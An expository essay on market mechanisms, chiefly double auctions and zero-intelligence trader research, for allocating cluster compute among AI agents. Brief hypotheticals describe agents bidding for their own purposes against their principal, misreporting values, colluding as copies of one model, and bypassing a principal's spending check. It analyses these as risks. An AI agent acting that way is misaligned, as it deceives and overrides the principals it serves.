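# Market mechanisms for allocating resources among AI agents of uncertain rationality

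## The allocation problem and how a double auction works

In a double auction, many buyers post bids, many sellers post asking prices (asks), and a fixed rule determines who trades with whom and at what price. Most large stock exchanges work this way, as do commodity exchanges and wholesale electricity markets. Economists like double auctions because they tend to move goods from those who can supply them most cheaply to those who want them most, even though no trader knows who those people are. Most of the evidence for this comes from human traders. AI agents, programs that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or firm, have now begun to trade too, and often nobody knows how well a given agent reasons about prices.

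Suppose a company runs a cluster of processors. Four agents each want one more hour on it tonight, and four others hold reserved hours that they could give up, with some harm to their own work. The company did not build these agents. It does not know what an hour is worth to any of them, or which of them could work out a sensible price. If it serves them in order of arrival, a trivial job may shut out an important one. If it instead asks each agent how urgent its work is, every agent has a reason to exaggerate.

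*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) points out that agents already share protocols for using tools, making payments and proving identity. None of these protocols determines who gets a scarce resource. A double auction is one mechanism that could.

### Early proposals for markets among programs

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer, in which the price moved with demand but more important projects still got better access. Miller and Drexler (1988) later proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs themselves should do the buying and selling. They called such software "agoric", from the Greek word for a meeting and market place.

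Their argument came largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Information about what a job is worth, and what it could do without, is scattered among thousands of programmers and their programs. A central scheduler applies general rules and has no access to most of this information, but each program can combine a price with information about its own work. For example, a program that stores old results in memory to avoid recomputing them should keep a result only while storing it costs less than recomputing it would. When the price of memory rises, the program drops the least useful results, without anyone else having to understand its work.

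In a companion paper, Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering*, worked the scheme out for processors. An ordinary scheduler runs jobs first come, first served. Theirs sells each slice of processor time to the highest bidder, so that a job can express its urgency in its bid. They ran into an awkward problem here: a program waiting for the processor is not running, so it cannot raise its bid, and if the going price stays above that bid it will wait forever. A double auction has the same defect, since bidders must be active in order to bid. Drexler and Miller's remedy was a bid that rises automatically with time. (Agents that can do their bidding from some other machine escape the problem.)

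Working systems followed, including POPCORN, an online market for processor time that used both one-sided and double auctions (Nisan 1998). But Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that such projects recur every few years and that the approach had not caught on in practice. Miller and Drexler had themselves warned that for small enough transactions, the cost of accounting and negotiation would exceed any gain.

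Miller and Drexler also recognized that the success of human markets doesn't show that simple programs would manage, because human markets run on intelligent people. They offered two pieces of evidence on how competent a program has to be. In laboratory double auctions, people who could communicate only through bids and acceptances had quickly reached the prices that theory predicts. Spencer Star had also run double auctions among programs with simple decision procedures, and these were comparably efficient. Five years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested the extreme case of traders that bid at random.

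### Value, cost and surplus

Each trader in the cluster market has one private number. For a buyer it is a *value*, the most it gains from having the hour, and for a seller it is a *cost*, the least it can receive without losing by selling. If a buyer with value v buys from a seller with cost c at price p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. These gains add up to v − c, so the price affects how the total gain is divided but not its size. The *surplus* of a market is v − c summed over all trades.

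*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a market small enough to check by hand, with four buyers, whose values are 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs are 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each can trade one unit. Ranking the buyers from highest value to lowest and the sellers from lowest cost to highest, then pairing them in order for as long as value exceeds cost, gives the largest possible surplus.

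| Rank | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 85 | −35 |

Three trades are efficient, and the surplus is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Pairing the three buyers and three sellers differently doesn't change the total, which is always the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost, 260 − 140. The buyer at 50 and the seller at 85 don't trade in the efficient allocation, and economists call them *extramarginal* traders.

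*Allocative efficiency* is the surplus that the market realises as a share of the largest possible surplus, here 120. The number of trades is a poor measure of it. If the third trade doesn't happen, the market loses a third of its volume but still realises 115, or 96 per cent. Conversely, all eight traders can trade at a profit if 100 buys from 85, 90 from 65, 70 from 45, and 50 from 30. These four trades realise a total surplus of only 85, or 71 per cent, because they include a seller who needs 85 for an hour and a buyer who gains only 50 from one.

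A *competitive equilibrium* is a price, or a band of prices, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. At a price of 60, three buyers want an hour but only two sellers offer one. At 80, two buyers want an hour and three sellers offer one. Between 65 and 70, three buyers and three sellers want to trade, the same six who trade in the efficient allocation. A planner who knew the right price could announce it and let each trader decide whether to trade, but finding that price seems to require knowing all eight private numbers.

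### The call market

A *call market* collects all the bids and asks first and then clears them together:

1. Each buyer submits a bid and each seller an ask, without seeing the others.
2. The exchange ranks the bids from high to low and the asks from low to high.
3. It matches the highest remaining bid with the lowest remaining ask for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask.
4. It sets a price. Rules differ here, and a common one takes a single price for everybody, halfway between the last matched bid and the last matched ask.

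If all eight traders report their true numbers, the exchange matches three pairs at a price of 67.50. The buyers gain 32.50, 22.50 and 2.50, and the sellers gain 37.50, 22.50 and 2.50. The total gain is 120.

Traders don't have to report their true values or costs, and some have a reason not to. The buyer at 70 can bid 66 instead, which lowers the price to 65.50 and raises its gain from 2.50 to 4.50. If it bids 64, its bid falls below the ask of 65, so the trade doesn't happen and the market loses 5 of surplus. The procedure still tolerates some misreporting. If every buyer bids 10 less than its value, the first two trades still go through and the market realises 115. The procedure requires bids and asks that overlap and put the traders in roughly the right order.

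### The continuous double auction

In a *continuous double auction*, orders arrive one at a time and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) uses a typical set of rules. The exchange displays the highest standing bid and the lowest standing ask. A new bid at or above the standing ask trades immediately at the ask price. A bid above the standing bid but below the standing ask becomes the new standing bid. The exchange rejects any other bid and applies the same rules to asks in reverse. Traders leave once they have bought or sold their unit.

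An evening's trading on the cluster might go like this. The seller with cost 45 opens with an ask of 80, and the buyer with value 90 bids 60. The seller with cost 30 then asks 58, which is below the standing bid, so she sells to that buyer at 60. Next, the buyer with value 100 bids 82, which is above the standing ask, and buys at 80. Finally, the seller with cost 65 asks 69, and the buyer with value 70 accepts. The total surplus is 60 + 55 + 5 = 120, the maximum possible, although two of the three prices, 60 and 80, were well outside the equilibrium band. A market can allocate resources efficiently even when its prices are far from equilibrium, so evidence about efficiency has to be considered separately from evidence about prices.

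The order in which traders arrive can also reduce the total gain from trade. Suppose the buyer with value 50 arrives early and bids 48, and the seller with cost 30 accepts. Both make a profit, but the cheapest hour has gone to an extramarginal buyer. The best the remaining traders can do is match 100 with 45 and 90 with 65. The buyer at 70 goes without, and the total gain is 100, or 83 per cent of the maximum. A call market that received the same bid of 48 alongside honest bids from the rest would have left the buyer with value 50 out. In return, the continuous market offers speed and a stream of public prices from which traders can learn.

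### Smith's experiments with human traders

These definitions don't guarantee that real traders will get anywhere near 120, because supply and demand schedules only limit what can happen. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) examines how traders behaved in a series of classroom markets that Vernon Smith began in 1955.

Smith divided the students at random into buyers and sellers and gave each a card with a number that no one else saw. Buyers were not to pay more than their number, and sellers were not to accept less. They were to treat the difference between their number and the contract price as profit. For five to ten minutes, anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Then Smith reopened the market for another "day" with the same cards. Edward Chamberlin had described an earlier classroom market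 in 1948, in which students walked about and haggled in pairs for a single period, typically making more trades than theory predicted. Smith changed the design so that everyone heard every bid and offer, and traders had several periods to learn.

For each period, Smith computed α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀, where P₀ is the predicted equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the actual prices around it. Because α measures distance from the predicted price rather than the average price, it stays high if prices converge on a different price. His first test had eleven cards on each side, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25, and a predicted outcome of six trades at $2.00.

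| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Number of trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Aldridge credits these experiments with near-full efficiency. Smith's tables record prices, quantities and the number of extramarginal traders who got a contract, but not the surplus. For two periods, the surplus can be worked out from these records. In period 5 there were six trades and no extramarginal trader took part, so the market must have realised the whole surplus of $7.50. Period 4, the busiest of the five, had one trade too many, and one extramarginal buyer and one extramarginal seller got contracts. Given the narrow range of prices, they can only have been the buyer at $1.75 and the seller at $2.25, which reduced the surplus to $7.00, or 93 per cent of the maximum.

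Most of the other tests also converged, with two exceptions. In test 4 every seller had the same cost, $3.10, so no seller would have gained anything at the predicted price. The sellers held out, and the average price stayed about twenty cents above the prediction. When Smith repeated the design with real money, including five cents just for making a trade, every trade was at $3.10 by the third period. What the traders stood to gain therefore mattered as well as the schedules. In test 8 only sellers could call out prices, and this rule changed the outcome. The buyers overpaid in the first period and refused high offers from then on, and prices stayed below equilibrium with no clear convergence.

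The traders in Smith's test 5 were graduate students of economic theory, and they converged faster than any other group, with α under 1 from the second period on. When Smith then handed out new buyer cards that raised demand, prices overshot the new equilibrium, and two sellers whose costs were above it managed to sell. Smith normally held supply and demand constant between periods, but he admitted that they rarely stay constant in real markets. On a computing cluster, where demand may change by the hour, traders might spend much of their time in the erratic phase that follows each change.

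Smith's main conclusion was that even small markets tend strongly towards the competitive equilibrium, as long as one can prohibit collusion and keep all bids, offers and transactions public. Struski and colleagues have since rerun his first test with language models instead of students, and found weaker convergence.

### Competence, aims and independence

An operator who knows nothing about an agent is ignorant of at least three separate things.

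One is its *competence*, meaning whether it can work out what an hour is worth for its task and bid sensibly. Incompetence can cause small or large losses. If the buyer at 70 misjudges the market and bids 60, the loss is 5, but if the buyer at 100 never bids, the others can achieve at most 85 out of 120.

An agent can bid faultlessly and still have the wrong *aims*. It trades for a principal, the person or organisation it is supposed to serve, and the value it bids on may differ from the principal's. Suppose the buyer with value 100 wants the hour for some purpose of its own, and the hour is worth only 20 to its principal. The auction runs exactly as before, and efficiency measured by the agents' values is 100 per cent. With 20 in place of 100, however, the same three trades yield 40, when the best available allocation would have yielded 85.

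Another consideration is *independence*, which means that an agent chooses its bids separately from the others. Agents may lack it because they communicate, or because they are copies of one model and reason alike even without communicating. If the three sellers with the lowest costs all ask 84, two buyers still trade, each paying 84. If the sellers with costs 30 and 45 make those sales, the surplus is 115, so efficiency barely changes. But the buyers' combined gain falls to 22, from 57.50 at the price the call market sets when everyone bids honestly. Sellers need a fair amount of competence to keep the price that high, so a lack of competence is hardly the problem.

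Smith's students differed in skill and in how fast they learned, but he set their aims by writing them on the cards, and he judged the market by the same cards. His result was also conditional on the absence of collusion. The experiments with random traders took nearly all the intelligence out of the bidding, but their designers still assigned the values and costs, and had each program draw its bids separately. A high efficiency score from such a market is evidence that poor bidding need not reduce efficiency much when the values and costs are correct and the traders act independently, but it cannot be evidence that either condition holds, because the design assumed both.

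Auction rules that make up for a trader's lack of skill might do nothing about a wrong objective. Aldridge argues that if good rules can get efficient results from nearly random traders, then rules matter even more for software whose objectives and strategies may be opaque. They may well matter more, but a random trader's objective is not opaque, because the experimenter sets it. When an agent's objective is wrong, good rules could even make the outcome worse, because an auction that reliably gives the hour to the highest bidder will also reliably give it to an agent that bids the most for the wrong reason.

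## Why random traders come close to full efficiency

In 1962, the year Smith published his classroom experiments, the economist Gary Becker asked how much of ordinary price theory would survive if people chose at random. The textbook explanation of why demand falls when a price rises is that shoppers weigh up their options and buy less. Becker pointed out that a budget has the same effect on shoppers who weigh up nothing. For example, someone with $10 who picks a quantity at random, anywhere from none to as much as she can afford, buys five units on average when the price is $1 and two and a half when it is $2. "Households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", he wrote, a line that Tubaro (2009) quotes in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*

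Becker left prices to an imaginary auctioneer, who announces one price after another until supply matches demand. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) put traders who choose at random into a real trading mechanism, Smith's double auction, and measured how much of the surplus they realised.

### The 1993 experiment

The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. As Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality*, his students first traded by hand in a computerised double auction and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of his too, so he and Gode wrote one. Its strategy took a single line of code:

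- A buyer bids a random price between 0 and its value, with every price equally likely.
- A seller asks a random price between its cost and 200, the highest price the market allowed.

Gode and Sunder called these programs zero-intelligence traders. They have no memory, ignore other quotes and don't try to make a profit. The rule above is the *constrained* version, which follows the no-loss constraint that a buyer never bids above its value and a seller never asks below its cost. The *unconstrained* version draws any price from 1 to 200, whatever the trader's value or cost. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute both that the constraint belongs to the market's rules and that prices in these simulations converge.

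*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the rest of the design. Each market had six buyers and six sellers. A trader could have several units to trade, but had to trade them in order, and knew only its own values or costs. The exchange cancelled all outstanding quotes after every trade. The human traders were graduate business students, who had four minutes to trade. The programs had thirty seconds, during which the computer repeatedly picked a trader at random to make the next quote. Gode and Sunder ran five of these markets, each with a different set of values and costs.

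| Traders | How they choose a price | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained random | Anything from 1 to 200 | 90.0, 90.0, 76.7, 48.8 and 86.0 per cent in the five markets |
| Constrained random | At random, but never at a loss | Close to 99 per cent |
| Business students | Their own judgement | Close to 99 per cent |

The figures for the two better groups come from Ladley's summary. He puts the unconstrained traders' efficiency at about 90 per cent, but this is the top of their range. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) gives their results for each market, and in one they lost more than half of the available surplus.

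Gode and Sunder didn't believe the result for the constrained traders at first. They spent months looking for errors in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

The random traders did worse than the students at dividing the surplus. Gode and Sunder measured this with *profit dispersion*, the square root of the average squared gap between each trader's actual profit and its profit at the equilibrium price. A market can be fully efficient and still have high profit dispersion. The evening's trading on the cluster described earlier, with prices of 60, 80 and 69, realised the full surplus. But compared with trading at a single price of 67.50, the seller at 45 made 12.50 more and the buyer at 100 made 12.50 less, and the profit dispersion across all eight traders was 7.3.

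*Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) reports that profit dispersion was higher for constrained random traders than for human students. It was higher still for unconstrained random traders, according to Ladley, and the students' dispersion tended to fall slightly from one trading day to the next, while the random traders' did not. So memory or strategy seems to affect who gets the surplus, even when it adds almost nothing to the total.

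### What the no-loss constraint changes

Suppose all eight traders in the cluster market quote unconstrained random prices from 1 to 200. The four buyers have values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. For any buyer and seller, the bid is at least as high as the ask about half the time, so everyone soon trades. However they are paired, the surplus is the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost, which is 310 − 225 = 85, or 71 per cent of the maximum.

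An efficiency score for unconstrained traders therefore mostly measures how much value is lost when nothing keeps extramarginal traders out. If the most expensive seller had a cost of 180 instead of 85, total costs would be 320, and the same random trading would destroy 10 of value instead of creating 85. This is probably why the unconstrained scores vary so much across the five markets.

Now impose the no-loss constraint, and let trading continue until no profitable pair remains. It can end in only four ways:

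| Who is left without a trade | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 50 and seller at 85 | 120 | 100% |
| Buyer at 70 and seller at 85 | 100 | 83% |
| Buyer at 50 and seller at 65 | 100 | 83% |
| Nobody | 85 | 71% |

In the second row the buyer at 50 has displaced the buyer at 70, and in the third row the seller at 85 has displaced the seller at 65. Unconstrained traders tend to reach the outcome in the last row. Constrained traders can reach it too, because all eight can be paired at a profit.

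So the constraint alone guarantees rather little, and even less in an example from Tubaro. Five buyers have values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 9, the buyer with value 8 buys from the seller with cost 7, and so on, every trade is profitable, but the total surplus is 5 when it could have been 15. Constrained random traders can get close to full efficiency only if bad pairings like these are rare.

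### The chance that two random quotes meet

We can work out how rare they are with basic geometry. Suppose a buyer with value v draws a bid uniformly at random between 0 and v, and a seller with cost c draws an ask uniformly at random between c and some upper limit M. Each pair of quotes is a point in a rectangle v wide and M − c high. All points are equally likely because the two draws are independent.

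The quotes meet if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Since the ask is never below c, this requires a bid between c and v, and an ask between c and that bid. These points form a right-angled triangle whose two short sides both have length v − c, so its area is (v − c)²/2. Dividing the triangle by the rectangle gives the chance of a trade:

P = (v − c)² / (2v(M − c))

This holds when v is above c and no higher than M. If v is below c, the chance is zero. With M = 200, as in the 1993 markets, the chances for a single exchange of quotes are:

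| | Seller at 30 | Seller at 45 | Seller at 65 | Seller at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 100 | 14.4% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 0.98% |
| Buyer at 90 | 11.8% | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0.12% |
| Buyer at 70 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Buyer at 50 | 2.4% | 0.16% | 0 | 0 |

Without the constraint, every entry in this table would be about 50 per cent. The constraint means that even a random quote carries some information about the trader who made it. The numerator is the square of the trade's surplus, so the most valuable trades are by far the most likely. In any one exchange of quotes, the buyer at 100 and the seller at 30 are about 109 times as likely to agree as the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65.

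If the market repeatedly picks one remaining buyer and one remaining seller at random to exchange quotes, the first trade involves an extramarginal trader only about 6 per cent of the time. If the first two trades match the buyer at 100 with the seller at 30 and the buyer at 90 with the seller at 45, displacement is no longer possible. The buyer at 50 can't afford either remaining seller, and the buyer at 70 can afford only the seller at 65.

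Displacement is a bigger risk when a low-cost seller still hasn't traded late in the day. If the buyer at 100 buys from the seller at 45, and the buyer at 90 buys from the seller at 65, then the seller at 30 can still trade with the buyers at 70 and 50. About one time in four, the buyer at 50 gets the hour instead of the buyer at 70, and total surplus falls by 20. Averaged over every possible sequence of trades, the surplus is about 116, or 97 per cent of the maximum. This calculation ignores standing bids, which should raise efficiency in a real continuous double auction because the buyer at 50 can't bid while a bid of 60 stands.

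The limit M has little effect on efficiency. A higher limit makes every trade slower, because more asks are above what any buyer can pay. But it doesn't change the relative chances of two buyers competing for the same seller. The buyer at 100 is always about six times as likely as the buyer at 50 to strike a deal with the seller at 30 on any one exchange. In simulations for a later paper, *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) found that raising the limit increased prices slightly and had a negligible effect on efficiency.

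The same table shows which trades a market loses if it closes too early. The buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 need more than 750 exchanges of quotes on average before they agree, but missing their trade loses only 5 of surplus.

This depends on how random traders go wrong. A random bidder keeps making new mistakes of every size, so sooner or later the buyer at 100 will bid 80 or 90. An agent with a fixed misconception may never do so. If the buyer at 100 is convinced that an hour should cost 25, it will never trade, however long the market stays open. Such an agent could still be far more sophisticated than a random bidder. The 1993 result is good evidence that traders can manage without intelligence, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much damage incompetent traders can do.

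### How market rules raise the lower bound

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, Gode and Sunder (1997) asked which features of a double auction matter most. They changed the rules and worked out how badly constrained random traders could do on average under each set. They attributed all lost surplus to three causes:

1. Traders make trades that lose money. In the cluster market, the buyer at 50 might buy from the seller at 85, which destroys 35.
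2. Traders fail to make profitable trades. The buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 might run out of time, which loses 5.
3. Extramarginal traders displace others. The buyer at 50 might take the place of the buyer at 70, which loses 20.

The no-loss constraint removes the first cause, provided that traders can also refuse offers. Repetition deals with the second. Sunder reports that expected efficiency is only 50 per cent if the auction ends after a single round of bids and asks. The formula above gives the same figure for a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 0 when asks go up to 1. Allowing further rounds raises the lower bound to 81 per cent.

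Limiting displacement requires other rules. Suppose one seller has a single unit, one buyer values it at 1, and an enormous crowd of other buyers each value it at β, between 0 and 1. If the seller picks a buyer at random, the unit almost certainly goes to someone in the crowd. Efficiency is then β, which can be as low as zero.

Suppose instead that each buyer makes a random bid of up to its value, that bids are binding, and that the highest bid wins. With so many bidders, the best bid from the crowd will be very close to β. The buyer who values the unit at 1 bids more than this with probability 1 − β, and efficiency is then 100 per cent. Otherwise somebody in the crowd wins, and efficiency is β. The expected efficiency is

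(1 − β) + β × β = 1 − β(1 − β)

which is lowest when β is one half. Its value there is 75 per cent, the same lower bound that Sunder gives for these two rules.

The expected loss, β(1 − β), is the probability of displacement, β, multiplied by the value lost when it happens, 1 − β. The expected loss is therefore 0.09 both when β is 0.1, where displacement is rare but loses 0.9, and when β is 0.9, where displacement is common but loses only 0.1. Probability and loss offset each other because the buyers who would lose the most value by winning the unit can also bid the least for it. No bidder makes this trade-off deliberately, since each draws a bid at random.

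If the exchange collects a round of quotes before matching them, letting the seller post asks as well raises the lower bound on efficiency from 75 to 81 per cent. A buyer from the crowd then displaces the best buyer only by bidding above both the best buyer's bid and the seller's ask, whereas in a one-sided auction outbidding the best buyer is enough.

Efficiency depends heavily on collecting the quotes before matching traders. If the seller instead accepts the first bid to arrive, and there are n buyers in the crowd, the chance of displacement is n/(n + 1), the same as with no market. For the same reason, a continuous double auction is less efficient with random traders than one that collects quotes first. Publishing the quotes also helps, because the traders who should trade can then outbid the others sooner.

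Gode and Sunder pointed out in 2003 that a market's rules can be observed and controlled, whereas traders' strategies are private. This may be the most useful part of the work for someone running a market among unfamiliar agents. The operator of the cluster can't inspect how an agent chooses its bids, but it can make bids binding, wait before matching them, and give priority to the highest.

Rules can also interfere with this process, even a price cap set above the equilibrium price. An operator might cap the price at 75 to protect buyers when the equilibrium price is between 65 and 70. The cap helps by keeping out the seller at 85, but it also makes the buyer at 100 less likely to outbid the buyer at 50. Without the cap, half of the random bids from the buyer at 100 are too high for the buyer at 50 to match, but only a quarter are if the exchange rejects every bid above 75. Gode and Sunder's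 2003 paper studies such caps. In its simulations of an earlier laboratory market, the cap barely changed efficiency, although it lowered the early prices.

The lower bound of 81 per cent is far below 99 per cent partly because it comes from a deliberately hard case, with an unlimited number of extramarginal traders. Efficiency is higher when there are fewer of them.

Another part of the efficiency probably comes from a rule in the 1993 design that each trader had to trade its most profitable unit first. A buyer with several units couldn't bid on its least valuable one until it had bought the rest. Gode and Sunder explained in 2003 that very few extramarginal units are therefore in the market at the start of a session, and they have little chance to displace other units. So they ran further simulations in which each trader had only one unit. They also tried a schedule with more harmful extramarginal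 units, where the worst outcome, with every unit traded, was 56 per cent efficiency instead of 88. A cluster where each agent wants a single hour would be more like these harder markets than the original five.

### Trading two goods

In all these markets the experimenter assigns each trader a fixed value or cost. Outside the laboratory, what a trader will give up for a good often depends on what it already has. An agent with plenty of processor time and little memory might trade several hours for a gigabyte, and fewer hours for the next one. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) tested random traders in such a market, with two goods and two groups of traders who start with different amounts of each.

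Such a market has no total surplus to maximise, so economists use a weaker standard. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if no further exchange could make one trader better off without making another worse off. When two groups divide fixed amounts of two goods, the Pareto optimal divisions form a line called the contract curve. The competitive equilibrium is one point on this line.

The random traders quoted exchange rates picked at random from those at which a small swap would leave them no worse off. When the highest bid exceeded the lowest ask, the swap went through at the midpoint, and everyone then quoted again based on their new holdings. Gode and colleagues simulated four such economies a hundred times each. In all four, trading ended within half the size of a single swap from the contract curve. It got this close because random quotes eventually hit on a swap that benefits both sides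 as long as one exists, so trading stops only when none is left.

The final allocations clustered around a point on the contract curve other than the competitive equilibrium. Each swap tended to split the difference between the worst rates the two sides would accept, and a series of such compromises doesn't generally lead to the equilibrium. However, the last prices were close to the equilibrium price.

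Gode and colleagues also ran one session with 28 people trading red and green chips. The experimenters assigned each combination of chips a score, called its utility. Twenty-six people ended up better off than they began. One group reached about 93 per cent of its equilibrium utility, and the other about 110 per cent. The participants walked around the room looking for partners, as in Chamberlin's early experiment, so this session didn't test the double auction.

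Reaching Pareto optimality is a weaker result than capturing 99 per cent of the surplus, because every point on the contract curve is Pareto optimal, including points where one side gets nearly all the gains. The two-good traders also had the advantage that they could correct earlier mistakes by trading again in either direction. The one-good markets prohibit reselling. Gode and Sunder noted in 2003 that with enough time and free reselling, those markets would always reach 100 per cent efficiency.

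The no-loss constraint is more demanding with two goods. In the 1993 markets, a buyer only had to compare its bid with one number. Here, a trader has to know whether any proposed swap would leave it better or worse off, given whatever it currently holds.

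## Where the no-loss constraint comes from and what random traders leave unexplained

A random trader can obey the no-loss constraint only if something compares each of its quotes with its value or cost. In the 1993 simulations a line of code did this, and Gode and Sunder counted that line as part of the market. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". In 2007 Gjerstad and Shachat objected that the line belongs to the trader. If they are right, the random traders had the kind of judgement that mattered most. In that case, someone who opens a market to unfamiliar agents can't count on the market to supply that judgement.

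### Budgets and judgement

Suppose a buyer has an amount of money M, values a unit at v and bids b. The exchange has good reason to require b ≤ M, because a buyer who bids more than she has may be unable to pay. But in the 1993 simulations M ≤ v also held, because each buyer could spend at most what the unit was worth to her. Only the two conditions together guarantee that b ≤ v.

Gjerstad and Shachat argue that no exchange would impose M ≤ v, the rule that a buyer can't carry more money than the good is worth to her. The organisers have no reason to care whether she does, and they can't find out. To enforce the rule, they would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. Even then, a buyer could get around the rule by lying about her value.

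If the market has no rule imposing that second condition, the constraint is what game theorists call *individual rationality*, meaning that a trader attempts only trades that leave it at least as well off as before. Such a trader has to recognise a bad deal but doesn't have to look for the best one.

Gode and Sunder explain their view most clearly in their 1997 paper, where they attribute efficiency to externally observable market rules, provided that traders stay within them. This is a fair description of a laboratory, where the experimenter assigns the values and the computer running the auction can therefore block any bid above them. In most other markets only the trader can observe its value, so a limit based on that value can't be an externally observable rule.

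The simulations alone can't show how much of the efficiency comes from the market rules. Constrained and unconstrained traders used the same exchange and differed only in the range of prices they drew from, so that range must explain the gap in efficiency between them. This supports Gjerstad and Shachat. But because the simulations held the rules fixed, they can't show that the rules don't matter, and Gode and Sunder later found large differences in efficiency between rules when every trader obeyed the constraint.

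Gjerstad and Shachat go too far in the other direction when they conclude that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for a Pareto optimal allocation. They cite a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter, under which random proposals reach such an allocation in finite time if nobody proposes a trade that would make them worse off. The theorem relies on unlimited retrading. Without resale, the cluster market can end with a surplus of 85 out of 120 even though all eight traders profit. The constraint isn't always necessary either. If the market contained only the three buyers and three sellers who ought to trade, any way of pairing them would realise the full 120.

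Most plausibly, the traders supply the no-loss constraint, and the rules determine how much surplus the market produces with it. Bankruptcy imposes a crude version from outside, because a dealer who keeps buying for 80 what she can resell for 50 eventually runs out of money. But bankruptcy takes effect only after the losses, and may never do so for an agent whose principal keeps adding money to its account.

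### What a spending cap can and can't do

An exchange can enforce a spending cap, b ≤ M, by holding the agent's money in advance and rejecting any bid above the balance. It does not need to know anything about the agent's work to do this.

Suppose the buyer at 50 in the cluster's call market has a balance of 100 and bids 95, while everyone else reports honestly. The exchange accepts the bid because 95 is below the cap. The three highest bids, now 100, 95 and 90, match the asks of 30, 45 and 65 at a price of 77.50. The buyer at 50 loses 27.50. The buyer at 70 goes without an hour, and total surplus falls from 120 to 100. The buyers at 100 and 90 also pay 10 more each than they would have if everyone had been honest.

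The damage is greater if all the buyers behave this way, each bidding at random up to a cap of 100, while the sellers still obey the no-loss constraint. Any buyer can then afford any seller. If trading goes on long enough, all four pairs trade and the surplus is 85, the same 71 per cent as with no constraint. A random bid now reflects the buyer's cap instead of its value, which is useful only if agents with more valuable work also have larger caps.

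Even a cap that matches an agent's total value can still let it overpay for one unit when it wants several. An agent that values one hour at 100 and a second at 50 might have a cap of 150. If it buys the first hour for 60, it has 90 left and can bid all of it on an hour worth 50. Gjerstad and Shachat similarly argue that the constraint in the original model works only if it applies to each unit separately.

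Sellers have no equivalent of a spending cap, because the exchange can check that a seller holds the hour it offers but not what giving it up would cost. If the seller whose cost is 85 asks 20 by mistake, it displaces the seller whose cost is 65, and the surplus again falls to 100.

### Enforcing the constraint on the principal's side

A principal that knows what a resource is worth to it can enforce the no-loss constraint, which the exchange can't do. It can place a small program between its agent and the exchange that forwards only bids at or below a stored limit. The agent then can't pay more than that limit, even if it bids as erratically as a random trader.

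Choosing the limit is the hard part. Sometimes the principal can calculate it. If a customer will pay 100 for a result by morning, and finishing it takes one more hour of processor time and 30 in other costs, the hour is worth 70. More often the value depends on what the agent already holds, how far the job has got and whether a cheaper substitute is available, so the program has to recalculate the limit as these change. To set a seller's limit, the program needs to know what the hour would produce if the seller kept it. The program must also control the only route to the exchange, because otherwise the agent could bypass the check.

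Asking the agent what an hour is worth defeats most of the purpose of the check, though many principals will be tempted to do it because the agent knows the job best. The check then guarantees only that the agent's bids are consistent with its own estimate. If the agent reports 95 for an hour that is worth 50, by mistake or to get the hour for another use, the program will forward a bid of 90.

Setting the limit too low out of caution also reduces the surplus. If the principal of the buyer at 100 sets a limit of 60 and the agent bids exactly that, the call market makes only two trades, which give the hours to the buyers at 90 and 70, and the surplus is 85. In this market, the loss is 35, more than the 20 lost when the buyer at 50 bid far above its value.

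### Why the prices seemed to converge

Gode and Sunder also claimed that the prices of constrained random traders converge to equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat compared 150 simulated trading periods with later periods from five sessions with human traders. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for humans.

Part of the disagreement is about what "converge" means. Gode and Sunder meant that prices get closer to equilibrium over the course of one period, which happens for a mechanical reason. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) illustrates it with a market in which the six buyers who should trade have values from 140 down to 65, and the six sellers have costs from 30 up to 55. The buyer at 140 and the seller at 30 tend to trade early, at any price between 30 and 140. If the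 others follow roughly in order, the last pair can trade only between 55 and 65, close to the equilibrium band of 55 to 60. The range of possible prices narrows because the traders with the most to gain have left. They all return when the next period starts, and random traders' prices are then as erratic as before.

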